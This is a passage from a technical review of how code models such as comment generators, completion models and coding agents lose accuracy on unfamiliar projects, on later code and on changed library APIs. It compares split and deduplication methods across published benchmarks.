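Nie and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their main results, but many near-duplicates remained. A class may have a dozen short methods that differ in one word, with comments that differ in the same word. The time-segmented data also has many revised methods. If a programmer changed one line of a method in 2020, the new version counts as new code, even though the old version may be in the training data, probably with the same comment.

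The appendix repeats the experiments with three stricter filters. The table gives the Transformer's BLEU scores, again starting with the mixed-project model.

| Test methods removed | Share removed | Unfamiliar project | Loss | Later code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates only | – | 58.1 → 14.1 | 44.0 (76%) | 65.6 → 56.3 | 9.3 (14%) |
| Same code as a training method | 16.5% | 52.8 → 12.9 | 39.9 (76%) | 63.2 → 53.5 | 9.7 (15%) |
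| Same comment as a training method | 56.3% | 32.9 → 12.6 | 20.3 (62%) | 30.5 → 19.8 | 10.7 (35%) |
| Over 90% similar in code and comment | 65.1% | 26.8 → 13.1 | 13.7 (51%) | 21.4 → 14.6 | 6.8 (32%) |

The cross-project score hardly changes from row to row, but the mixed-project score falls by more than half, so the project loss shrinks from 44.0 points to 13.7 under the strictest filter. Most of the original loss therefore came from the absence of near-copies that only a project seen in training can supply.

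Removing near-copies from the test set makes time shift look worse, at least in relative terms. The Transformer lost 14% of its score on later code when the test set included near-copies and 32% when it didn't. A model trained on a project's old code does well on its new code partly because much of the new code resembles the old. The loss from changing projects is still larger than the loss from time, but removing near-copies narrows the gap from 76% versus 14% to 51% versus 32%. The filtered tests leave out the routine methods that make up most of a real codebase, so they measure a model's performance on unusual code better than its average performance.

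### Larger datasets and smaller losses

Other researchers have found that models lose between a quarter and about three quarters of their score on unfamiliar projects. In *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, LeClair and McMillan (2019) used Funcom, a dataset of 2.1 million Java methods from more than 28,000 projects. They trained a standard encoder-decoder network on four random splits by function (mixed-project) and four by project. The average BLEU score was 23.02 by function and 17.41 by project, a loss of 5.6 points or 24%. They report the same gap as an increase of nearly a third because they measure it from the lower score.

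LeClair and McMillan's test sets contain different methods, but each has about 100,000 methods from a great many projects, so a few difficult projects should have little effect on the results. The four results from splitting the data by project range from 16.73 to 17.99, and the lowest result from splitting it by function is 20.97. These results exclude automatically generated code. When LeClair and McMillan put it back, the average for splits by project rose only to about 18, but the four results ranged more widely, from 15.66 to 19.11, because some projects have much more generated code than others.

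*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* compares splits on Funcom and on CodeSearchNet, a dataset of about 496,000 Java methods. For CodeSearchNet, it also tests a split by class, which keeps the methods of each class together but allows a project to appear in both the training and test sets. The figures are BLEU scores.

| Model | CodeSearchNet, by method | By class | By project | Funcom, by method | By project |
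|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (NCS) | 25.17 | 17.96 | 6.66 | 29.03 | 18.07 |
| Rencos | 19.56 | 14.37 | 6.65 | 23.81 | 15.47 |
| Astattgru | 15.83 | 11.72 | 6.86 | 21.73 | 15.58 |
| CodeNN | 12.71 | 9.57 | 3.32 | 18.68 | 12.64 |
| Deepcom | 7.85 | 6.14 | 1.98 | 11.65 | 9.12 |

On CodeSearchNet, the Transformer scored 18.5 points lower when the data was split by project than when it was split by method. Keeping all methods of a class in the same part of the split accounts for 7.2 of those points, so a considerable part of the advantage of a familiar project comes from methods in the same class. The other 11.3 points come from the rest of the project.

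The Transformer's relative loss was 74% on CodeSearchNet and 38% on Funcom, compared with 76% in Nie and colleagues' experiment. Funcom has about 1.9 million training methods, CodeSearchNet about 450,000 and Nie and colleagues' data about 51,000. A larger training set may therefore reduce the loss, perhaps because it is more likely to include a project that resembles the new one. The evidence is weak, since the datasets also differ in their choice of projects and the papers compute BLEU differently. The CodeSearchNet and Funcom experiments also include smaller training sets, but only with a split by method. Repeating those experiments with a split by project would test the effect of training set size directly.

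The team concluded that the ranking of models stays basically the same however the data are split, so one split is enough for a fair comparison. This seems too optimistic. On CodeSearchNet, the Transformer, Rencos and Astattgru are several points apart in the split by method but within 0.21 points of each other in the split by project, where Astattgru is nominally first. Its score there varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the three are effectively tied, and their differences in the split by method are no reason to prefer one of them for new projects. All five models also write comments word by word, and none is limited to complete answers from the training data, as code2vec is. That limit caused the clearest reversal.

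### Which score applies to a team's own code

If a company trains a comment generator on its own repositories and uses it on the code its programmers write next, a cross-project score understates how well the model will do, because the company's conventions, helper functions and recurring phrases are already in the training data.

On Nie and colleagues' third shared test set, older code from the test projects helped far more than recent code from other projects. The set has 2,220 methods from 2020, all from the test projects. The cross-project model, trained on other projects' code up to the end of 2020, scored 14.3 BLEU. The time-segmented model scored 56.1, although it was trained only on code written before 2019, because that code included earlier work from the test projects.

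Again, much of the benefit came from near-copies. With the strictest filter, the scores were 11.6 and 15.1. Whether this matters to the company depends on the task. Allamanis argues that copies do not belong in a test of code completion, because a developer who wants to duplicate a passage will paste it rather than ask the model to predict it. But he notes that they do belong if the tool will be used on code that contains copies, as when it restores the names in scrambled code that includes well-known libraries. Comment generation is closer to this second case, because routine methods need comments too. For this team, 56.1 is therefore a fair estimate of the average result, while 15.1 is a better guide to the result for methods unlike any earlier ones.

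A mixed-project score would be too high even for this company, because mixing lets the model learn from code written alongside or after the test code. LeClair and McMillan give the example of a programmer who asks for comments at revision 75 of a project that eventually reaches revision 100. A realistic experiment may train on revisions 1 to 74 but not on later ones. In Nie and colleagues' data, breaking this rule raised the Transformer's score from 56.3 to 65.6.

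None of these splits covers the case where a supplier trains a model today and sells it next year to a company whose code was not in the training data. Testing that case requires code that is both later than the training data and from other projects. Nie and colleagues propose such a test for future work.

### How researchers split and deduplicate code now

Many studies still use older datasets. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* found that about 55% of the studies it reviewed relied on large benchmarks such as CodeSearchNet and TL-CodeSum, the latter of which contains many exact copies.

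Newer benchmarks often separate training and test data more strictly. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), which tests completion of hardware description code, allows no repository or file to appear in both. It computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each example and discards test examples whose hash matches one from training. This catches copies that are identical apart from spacing, but misses a copy in which even one variable has been renamed. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) notes that excluding test repositories by name is not enough, because other repositories contain copies of their files, so it also searches for shared runs of 15 tokens. For tests within one repository, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a split that keeps each class together with the classes it inherits from and those that inherit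 from it.

In software security, the choice of split still matters for pretrained models. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting vulnerable Java code, the pretrained model UniXcoder had an F1 of 44.6 on a random split and 29.8 on a split by project, a loss of 14.8 points, or 33%. *JavaVulBench* recommends the split by project as the default. However, *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) found some benchmark code in a model's pretraining data, so even a split by project cannot guarantee that the test code is new to the model.

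Splits by date also need care because the make-up of a dataset can change over time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) reports that CodeBERT's F1 fell from 88 to 58 under a split by date. It attributes most of the drop to the make-up of the dataset, including a falling share of vulnerable code, and little of it to changes in how programmers write.

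Near-copies are a much larger problem when a model is trained on the full history of a project. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured 306 public repositories and found that a typical history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Removing exact duplicates has almost no effect, because each version of a file differs slightly from the last. Removing near-duplicates with a standard tool leaves about two copies. In the typical repository, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file is new, and in 19 large, long-running projects the median was 1.9%. If a time-segmented test counts every changed file as new code, roughly nine tenths of the text the model has to predict may have existed before the cut-off date.

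## Why code from an unfamiliar project is harder to predict

When Nie and colleagues removed near-copies from their test data, their Transformer still lost half its BLEU score on unfamiliar projects, so a lack of near-copies cannot be the only reason for the drop. Code from an unfamiliar project is also harder to predict because programmers in each project invent their own identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes), call functions that exist only in that project, follow local conventions for names and comments, and write code about a particular subject, such as parcels or patients. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) list similar causes in *WILDS*.

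### Which tokens stay predictable

Suppose a model trained on other projects has to complete this code from a delivery company, one token at a time.

```java
List<Parcel> heavy = new ArrayList<>();
for (Parcel parcel : depot.pendingParcels()) {
    if (parcel.getWeight() > MAX_VAN_LOAD) {
        heavy.add(parcel);
    }
}
```

| Tokens | What determines them | Likely result on a new project |
|---|---|---|
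| `for`, `if`, brackets, semicolons | Java's grammar | Mostly right |
| `ArrayList`, `add` | Java's standard library, which most Java projects use | Mostly right |
| `parcel` in the third and fourth lines | The line that introduces the variable | Often right, if the model can reuse a recent name |
| `getWeight` | A naming convention | Uncertain, since other projects would write `weight` |
| `pendingParcels` | The company's own `depot` code | Wrong, unless the model can read that code |
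| `Parcel`, `MAX_VAN_LOAD` | The subject matter and a programmer's choice of words | Mostly wrong at the first use |

A model trained on the company's other files would have a good chance of predicting each row correctly, because those files probably use `pendingParcels` and `MAX_VAN_LOAD` too.

### New names and closed vocabularies

Older completion models had a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of words from the training data. They replaced every other word with a single "unknown" token, so they could not recognize or generate `pendingParcels` unless it was on the list. This works fairly well for English, where new words soon become rare as a collection of text grows, but programmers keep inventing identifiers.

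Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, used 13,362 Java projects to measure how many of the distinct words in unfamiliar test projects were missing from the vocabulary. The table shows the results.

| Unit of vocabulary | Distinct units | Missing from full vocabulary | Missing from the 75,000 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tokens | 11.6 million | 42% | 79% |
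| Parts of names, split at capitals and underscores | 1.27 million | 8% | 20% |
| Subwords | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The second column of percentages matters more in practice, because a network with millions of output words is too slow to train. The percentages are shares of distinct words, so a name that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. The share of missing words is much lower when every occurrence in the code is counted.

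Subwords give a model an open vocabulary, meaning that it can write any name, if necessary one character at a time. Karampatsis and colleagues produced them with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. After thousands of merges, a common word such as `exception` is one unit, while a rare name such as `DefaultMutableTreeNode` consists of several, in this case `Default`, `Mutable` and `TreeNode`.

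A closed vocabulary can make new projects look easier to predict than they are. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, limited their neural networks to about 74,000 words. They measured completion by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each token, the model lists ten candidates, and the score is 1 if the first is correct, 1/2 if the second is, and so on, or 0 if none is. MRR is the average of these scores. On unfamiliar projects, their larger network had an MRR of 67.9% when "unknown" counted as a correct prediction of an unlisted word, and 57.4% when it did not. The lower figure is the relevant one, because the suggestion "unknown" doesn't help a programmer who needs the word `pendingParcels`.

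Subwords let a model write any name, but they do not provide information about which name a programmer chose. Karampatsis and colleagues compared closed and open vocabularies in recurrent networks, which read code one unit at a time. The table gives the networks' MRR on Java.

| Vocabulary | Training projects | New project | New project, after updates on its code | Identifiers only, after updates |
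|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 107 | 62.3 | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| Subwords | 107 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 |
| Subwords | 13,362 | 70.8 | 79.9 | 59.0 |

On new projects, the open vocabulary raised the score by only 1.5 points. After the networks had updated their parameters on files from the test project, its advantage grew to 6.0 points overall and 15.5 points on identifiers alone. Apparently a network needs both the ability to produce a new name and some examples of its use.

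### Names repeat close to where programmers introduce them

A new name is unpredictable the first time it appears, but programmers then reuse it, usually nearby. A local variable in Java may appear ten times in one method and nowhere else, and a class name may recur throughout one folder but rarely outside it. Hellendoorn and Devanbu built a completion model based on this pattern.

Hellendoorn and Devanbu's model counts how often each token follows the few tokens before it. A conventional model of this type keeps one set of counts for all its training code, but theirs keeps separate counts for the outside projects, for each folder from the top of the current project down to the current file's folder, and for the file itself, which they called a cache. To predict what follows `depot.`, the model looks up this context in every set and averages the results, giving the most weight to the nearest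 code. If outside projects never use `depot`, their counts have no influence. If neighbouring files often contain `depot.pendingParcels`, the model ranks `pendingParcels` first.

In one test, the model could use every file in a project except the one it had to predict. Hellendoorn and Devanbu measured the model's average surprisal in bits, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. The last column below converts this average into a typical probability, $2^{-\text{bits}}$.

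| Counts the model used | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| All code in one pool | 5.30 | 2.5% |
| One pool, plus the current file | 3.32 | 10% |
| Separate counts for each folder | 2.94 | 13% |
| Separate counts for each folder, plus the current file | 2.23 | 21% |

All four versions had the same project files, so the improvement came from giving nearby code more weight. Neighbouring files helped even more than the earlier part of the current file. In 2017 this simple counting method beat the neural networks. With an unlimited vocabulary, its MRR was 81.8, against 63.8 for the best network, although both could learn from the test project during testing.

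By 2020 the subword networks had overtaken it, but code from the test project still helped. Increasing the number of training projects more than a hundredfold, from 107 to 13,362, raised the subword network's score on new projects by 7.1 points. Updating the network trained on 107 projects with a modest amount of the test project's own code raised the score by 13.3 points.

### Internal APIs, conventions and subject matter

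An internal API is the set of classes and functions that a project's programmers write for their own use. To complete `depot.` correctly, a model needs a list of the methods `depot` offers and some indication of when programmers call each one. The source code directly provides only the list. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two language models on the source code of software libraries, pairing each function's name and description with its implementation. On tasks that required calls to those libraries, the fine-tuned models did worse than the unmodified ones in every setting. The training examples taught the models to write the functions rather than to call them, so examples of calls might have worked better.

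A model can make wrong predictions even on familiar code if the project follows different conventions. One team names the counting method from the first section `countSpaces`, while another names it `getSpaceCount`. This is a form of concept shift, because the input is the same but the expected answer differs. Training on more code from other projects can teach a model that both forms exist, but not which one a particular team uses.

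Comments follow conventions too. One team starts every comment with "Returns", another with "This method returns", and many teams reuse whole sentences. Repeated comments account for more than half of the advantage that Nie and colleagues' Transformer had on familiar projects. Not all of this repetition is due to convention, because programmers also copy code along with its comment.

A project's subject matter affects the model's input as well as the answer. A summarisation model relies on names in the code to work out what a method is for, and names made of unfamiliar jargon are less helpful. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested this reliance by replacing the names in a set of Python classes with uninformative ones and asking current language models to summarise the methods. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 12 points on average. It barely changed on solutions to programming contests, where names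 are usually short and carry little meaning. An unfamiliar but descriptive name should do less damage than an uninformative one, so these losses are probably an upper limit for ordinary new projects.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen repositories in Py150

Koh and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes on code completion. Their benchmark has ten datasets, one of which, Py150, consists of 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories. They divided the repositories at random and then set aside some files from the training repositories, which gave them these sets:

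- The training set has 79,866 files from 5,477 repositories.
- The test set for seen repositories has 20,000 other files from the same group of repositories.
- The test set for unseen repositories has 39,974 files from 2,471 repositories that supplied no training files.
- Two smaller sets, with 5,000 files from seen repositories and 5,160 files from 261 unseen ones, served for validation.

Koh and colleagues used CodeGPT, a transformer that predicts the next token and was pretrained on CodeSearchNet. They put every repository that appears in both CodeSearchNet and Py150 in the training set, so neither test set contains code from a repository used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on the training files.

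They also tried three training methods that researchers had developed to make models robust to distribution shift, with each repository as a separate group:

- CORAL pushes the model towards internal representations with similar averages and correlations in every group.
- IRM penalises representations that would need a different final layer for each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.

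The table shows accuracy on seen and then unseen repositories, with losses in points and relative losses in brackets.

| Training method | Class and method names (%) | Loss | All tokens (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4 → 67.9 | 7.5 (10%) | 74.5 → 69.6 | 4.9 (7%) |
| CORAL | 70.6 → 65.9 | 4.7 (7%) | 70.8 → 67.9 | 2.9 (4%) |
| IRM | 67.3 → 64.3 | 3.0 (4%) | 68.3 → 66.4 | 1.9 (3%) |
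| Group DRO | 70.8 → 65.9 | 4.9 (7%) | 71.0 → 67.9 | 3.1 (4%) |

With standard training, accuracy on class and method names was 7.5 points lower for code from unfamiliar projects. Harder test projects are unlikely to explain the drop, because Koh and colleagues assigned thousands of repositories to the training and test sets at random. Copied passages within a repository may explain part of it.

The robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap, but only by lowering accuracy on seen repositories more than on unseen ones. Standard training was still the most accurate on unseen repositories. Koh and colleagues found that weak penalties worked slightly better than strong ones for CORAL and IRM, which also suggests that the penalties reduced accuracy. All three methods discourage a model from fitting some repositories much better than others. This may suit code poorly, because a good prediction often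 depends on details of one project.

### Why naming loses more than completion

Koh and colleagues report accuracy on class and method names separately because programmers mainly use completion for these names. An average over all tokens gives more weight to punctuation and keywords, which all Python programs share. In the unseen repositories, punctuation and keywords make up 41% of tokens, while class and method names make up only 12%.

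These shares give a rough idea of where the overall loss of 4.9 points came from. Class and method names contributed $0.12 \times 7.5 = 0.9$ points. If accuracy on punctuation and keywords did not change, accuracy on the remaining 47% of tokens, which include variable names, numbers and text strings, must have fallen by about 8.5 points. The low overall loss would then be an average of almost no loss on two fifths of the tokens and about 8 points on the rest.

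Method naming has no easy tokens to raise the average. Each method supplies one answer, and that answer consists entirely of words that a programmer chose. Exact match makes the task harder still, because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. Suppose that a name has three parts and that a model predicts each with CodeGPT's accuracy on class and method names. If errors in the three parts are independent, the chance of a fully correct name is

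$$0.754^3 = 0.43 \text{ on seen repositories}, \qquad 0.679^3 = 0.31 \text{ on unseen ones.}$$

If a name has three parts and errors in them are independent, a relative loss of 10% on each part becomes a relative loss of 27% on the whole name. Errors tend to occur together, so the true loss would be somewhat lower.

Completion also benefits more from local repetition than method naming does. When a programmer types `heavy.add(`, the name `parcel` has already appeared nearby. A method-naming model often has to produce a name without seeing any other use of it.

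These differences, together with code2vec's fixed list of names, help explain why naming lost more than twice as much of its accuracy as completion did on Hadoop and Elasticsearch in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Current language models on seen and unseen repositories

Unseen code is harder to find for a current language model, because its training data may include most public repositories. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, used dates to separate seen from unseen code. They took 200 Python classes from repositories in CodeSearchNet, a common training dataset, and 200 from repositories created after 31 March 2025. They applied the same filters to both groups, such as a minimum of ten stars and 50 commits on GitHub.

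Rahman and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the outline of each class, with its method names and descriptions, and had them write the code. They then ran that code against tests that a program had generated from the original classes. On real classes, the models passed between 25% and 34% of the tests. Six of the seven showed no significant difference between seen and unseen repositories, and the difference for the seventh, GPT-OSS, was negligible.

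Familiarity with a project may still help models predict its code, despite this result. CodeSearchNet contains separate functions rather than whole classes, and Rahman and colleagues could only assume that the models had trained on it. The outline also gave the models the method names, which removes one of the main difficulties of a new project. Most importantly, the models could not read the rest of the repository, including its internal APIs, for either group of classes. The unseen classes were also longer, averaging 188 lines against 74 for the seen classes, although the difference was not statistically significant.

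The same models passed 84% to 88% of the tests on ClassEval, a set of classes that researchers wrote for testing. Missing internal APIs explain only part of this gap. It was slightly larger for classes that depend heavily on other code, but it was still large for classes with few dependencies.

Two other benchmarks do show an advantage for familiar material. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents, which are language models that can search files, edit them and run commands. The best agent fixed 22.96% of reported problems in repositories from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, but 18.89% in other repositories, even though these were generally smaller and simpler. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about 134 Java projects was much lower for questions posted after the models' training ended. Newer questions may also be harder or concern newer features, so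 familiarity may not be the only cause.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised familiar repositories instead of looking for new ones, to hold difficulty constant. The repositories came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from well-known Python projects. In one version, each project's own files, classes and functions were consistently renamed, so that `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, while names from Python and outside libraries stayed the same and the code still did the same thing.

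Renaming identifiers alone reduced the share of problems solved by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 8% to 17%, for the three models Chen and colleagues tested this way. Reordering functions within files reduced it by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting the code around the fault reduced it by 1.2 to 2.8. Names therefore seem to matter more than layout or style, but the comparison is not quite even, because the team renamed identifiers throughout each repository but reordered and rewrote only the code relevant to the repair.

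Renaming may do harm simply because the new names are misleading, as when a query is called a ledger. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all their changes to 110 problems that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. It solved 17.27% of them whether or not the changes were applied. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had reduced its score from 46.8% to 35.6%, a relative loss of 24%. This suggests that the model had relied on remembered names in the older problems. However, a 24% loss on the new set would have meant only four or five fewer solutions, and the test could easily have missed a difference that small by chance.

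In the renamed repositories, DeepSeek-v4-Flash also took more actions per problem, an average of 98 instead of 46. On one problem from Django, a web framework, an agent took 37 actions before any changes and 217 with all of them in place, mostly because it had to search for code it had previously found immediately. It made the same repair both times.

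## What later releases change and what they leave alone

A new release of a project, a language or a library usually leaves most existing code unchanged. A model's accuracy over the whole release therefore falls much less than its accuracy on the changed parts.

### How unchanged code hides a loss

Suppose a model has an accuracy of $a_0$ on a project's old code, and a later release changes a share $s$ of the methods. If accuracy stays at $a_0$ on the unchanged methods and falls to $a_1$ on the others, the average loss is

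$$a_0 - \big[(1-s)\,a_0 + s\,a_1\big] = s\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

If accuracy on unchanged code stays the same, the average loss is the share of changed code times the loss on that code. In an invented example, 90% of methods are unchanged and stay at 30% accuracy, while the other 10% fall to 20%. The average falls to 29%. This is a loss of 1 point, or 3% in relative terms, compared with 10 points, or 33%, on the changed code.

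That is close to the 0.82-point loss in method naming that Li and colleagues measured between the 2013 and 2021 releases. If a tenth of the methods in their test had changed, the loss on those methods would be about 8 points, and if half had changed, it would be under 2. The share of methods that changed is unknown, so the result fits either case.

*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models complete calls to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. One of the models, CodeGen, was trained on data that ends in 2022. Between the 2022 and 2024 versions of Matplotlib, CodeGen's score on newly added functions fell from 56.3 to 41.4, a loss of 14.9 points or 27%. Its score on all functions fell from 60.0 to 58.6, or by 1.5 points (2%). If nothing else changed, new functions must have made up about a tenth of the test, as in the invented example.

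### New code in an old project

Code changes in three ways: programmers add code to an existing project, the language gains new features, and outside libraries add, alter or remove functions.

New code in an old project is probably the easiest kind of new code for a model trained on that project. Nie and colleagues' Transformer lost 14% of its score on such code, or 32% when near-copies were excluded. Unchanged text also dilutes the new text within files. In the typical repository that Chopra measured, less than a tenth of the text in a changed file was new.

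A test of new code also has to control what else the model can read. If a researcher asks a model to write a function that a programmer wrote in version 1.2 but supplies the project's latest version as context, that context may include later code that calls the function. *HumanEvo* (2024), a benchmark for writing code within existing projects, examines this problem by testing models first with the version just before the programmer committed the function, then with up to ten later versions.

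### Code in older and newer versions of Java

The main evidence on changes in the programming language comes from *On the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Code Completion Across Programming Language Versions* by Ciniselli, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2024). They fine-tuned CodeT5 only on Java 8 code and tested it on nine versions, from Java 2 (1998) to Java 17 (2021). The code came from 784 open-source projects whose build files state their Java version.

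The model had to fill three kinds of gap:

- the last three to ten tokens of a statement
- a whole construct, such as the condition of an `if` or a loop
- a block of up to three statements between curly brackets

Only exact matches counted as correct. The team balanced the test sets so that methods from different versions had similar lengths and similarly large gaps. They also repeated everything with a CodeT5 network that had no pretraining, because the pretraining data contained several versions of Java.

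Accuracy was highest on Java 8, where the pretrained model correctly filled as many as 70% of token gaps. On other versions, accuracy was lower by between 11 percentage points (blocks in Java 5, without pretraining) and 37 (blocks in Java 2, with pretraining). The next table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct completion were on Java 8 than on the other versions for the model without pretraining. The odds are the number of correct completions divided by the number of wrong ones.

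| Test code | Released | Tokens | Constructs | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java 2 | 1998 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 13.73 |
| Java 5 | 2004 | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| Java 6 | 2006 | 1.69 | 1.92 | 2.28 |
| Java 7 | 2011 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 2.16 |
| Java 11 | 2018 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 2.65 |
| Java 14 | 2020 | 2.06 | 2.51 | 3.92 |
| Java 16 | 2021 | 1.83 | 2.27 | 3.66 |
| Java 17 | 2021 | 1.78 | 3.05 | 2.64 |

Other figures in the paper imply that this network correctly filled roughly 60% of token gaps and a third of block gaps on Java 8. From there, the ratios for Java 17 imply that accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points on tokens (24% of the Java 8 accuracy) and 17 points on blocks (about half). For constructs, the loss would be 22 to 27 points if accuracy on Java 8 was between 40% and 60%.

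These losses are much larger than those Li and colleagues found over seven years of releases, but the newer language version is probably not the main reason. Each project in the data has one Java version. The Java 8 test methods are a random sample from the same projects as the training methods, while the test methods for every other version come from projects that supplied no fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore changes the project and the language version together.

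The table also suggests that changing projects has a large effect. For tokens, most of the loss in accuracy appears at the first step away from Java 8 in either direction, and accuracy on Java 17 is only slightly worse than on Java 11. A change of project would cause a sudden drop like this, whereas changes to the language over time should lower accuracy gradually. Java 2 is an exception, and the language may matter more there.

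New library functions can explain very little of the loss. Ciniselli and colleagues found functions introduced after Java 8, such as `List.of`, in less than 1% of test cases, so those cases could lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point even if the model got every one wrong. The model tended to do worse on them in Java 11, 14 and 17, but not consistently in Java 16, and each comparison had only about 43 cases. New syntax could account for some of the remaining loss. A direct check would be to hold out some Java 8 projects entirely and measure how much accuracy falls on them.

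The same problem affects the gains from further training. The team fine-tuned the Java 8 model for five more passes on leftover methods from each of the other versions. For the network without pretraining, accuracy rose by 11 points on average. On Java 2, block accuracy rose from 3% to 33%. On the other versions, accuracy rose by 3 to 15 points for tokens, 7 to 39 for constructs and 4 to 29 for blocks. Accuracy on Java 8 fell by about 4 points on average.

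Such gains from so little data are suspicious. The Java 2 model was trained on only 1,530 extra methods, and the Java 17 model on only 915. The average project in the data supplied about 1,340 methods, so all 4,530 Java 2 methods may come from three or four projects. The extra training could have taught the model those projects' names and coding style as much as an old version of Java. A company that fine-tunes on its own code would benefit either way, but the result does not show that a thousand methods are enough to teach a model a new language version.

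### Functions that libraries add, change or remove

When a library changes its API (the functions and classes it offers to other programs), the correct completion can change too, as happened with `torch.gels()`.

To measure how often models suggest outdated functions, Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries and ran seven language models on 28,125 completion prompts. The models used the deprecated function at rates of 25% to 38%, according to Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs Lag Behind*.

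Models also make the opposite mistake of suggesting newer functions for the many projects that stay on an old version of a library. Kuhar and colleagues tested StarCoder2, released in 2024, on functions that Matplotlib was about to remove. It scored 57.1 on such functions in the 2023 version and 38.6 in the 2019 version, while its overall scores were 66.1 and 61.8. Newer training data can thus make a model worse for people who have not upgraded, perhaps because old functions make up a smaller share of that data.

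Some benchmarks contain only code affected by changes, so unaffected code does not dilute their results. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 Python completion problems written around changes that break existing code. One problem is to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the charting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the plot's bandwidth with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The best models of mid-2025 solved 48% to 51% of the problems, although every prompt stated the version and most of the versions were old enough to be in the models' training data. Showing a model the error message from a failed test raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

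These scores do not measure a loss of accuracy, because the benchmark has no matching problems about unchanged functions. Half of the problems might be hard for other reasons. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* by running each of 316 tasks with both an older and a newer set of libraries.

Changes to an existing function seem to be harder for models than additions or replacements. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models whose training data all came from before December 2023. They gave each model descriptions of 270 library updates and asked for an example of each updated function in use. About 75% of the answers used the update, and 43% of those ran without an error. When the prompt also included the full documentation, these shares rose to 93% and 66%. By these figures, the share of all answers that both used the update and ran was about 32%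 with the description alone and 62% with the documentation.

Even with documentation, only 58% of the answers that used a modified function ran. The old and new forms share a name, so a model may follow the pattern most common in its training data and add a parameter that no longer exists. When a function is replaced, the new name is a clue. The replacements were also not all new, since 27 of the 45 deprecated functions in the test dated from before the models' training ended.

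### Stable and evolving functions in the same release

The most detailed evidence comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, June 2026), which compares functions that changed with functions that stayed the same, in the same releases of the same libraries. It tracks the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions. A function is stable if it has the same parameters in every version, and evolving if developers added it, removed it or changed its parameters between versions.

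They tested 13 models: five from OpenAI, three from Google, two from Anthropic and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In the first of three tasks, a model completes a missing call in code from a real GitHub project that names its exact library version. In the second, it names a function from a description. In the third, it lists a function's parameters from memory. The table gives PyTorch scores for stable functions and then evolving ones, with losses in points and relative losses in brackets. The completion prompts here describe the missing function but don't give the library version.

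| Model | Completing a call | Naming a function | Listing parameters (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 → 89.0: 1.4 (2%) | 92.3 → 84.3: 8.0 (9%) | 95.7 → 86.1: 9.6 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.9 → 77.2: 4.7 (6%) | 90.7 → 79.8: 10.9 (12%) | 94.8 → 84.4: 10.4 (11%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8 → 75.2: 9.6 (11%) | 83.4 → 63.7: 19.7 (24%) | 93.2 → 76.1: 17.1 (18%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 → 66.6: 9.7 (13%) | 83.6 → 54.8: 28.8 (34%) | 83.9 → 63.0: 20.9 (25%) |
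| Qwen3.5 397B | 70.4 → 63.7: 6.7 (10%) | 80.2 → 50.3: 29.9 (37%) | 85.7 → 62.9: 22.8 (27%) |

All five models lost less accuracy when they completed real code than when they had to name functions or list parameters. Real code offers more clues, and programmers mostly call well-known functions. GPT-5.5's loss of 1.4 points on completion is within the margin of error. On NumPy, some models completed evolving functions better than stable ones. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 77.0 on evolving functions and 75.8 on stable ones, so the two groups evidently differ in difficulty for reasons other than change.

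Accuracy on stable functions stayed nearly flat from the oldest release to the newest, while accuracy on evolving functions fell. On PyTorch, the average gap between the two groups across tasks grew from 7.5 points in the oldest release to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, from 7.5 to 20.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores rose when the models reasoned before answering, but the gap still grew at about the same rate.

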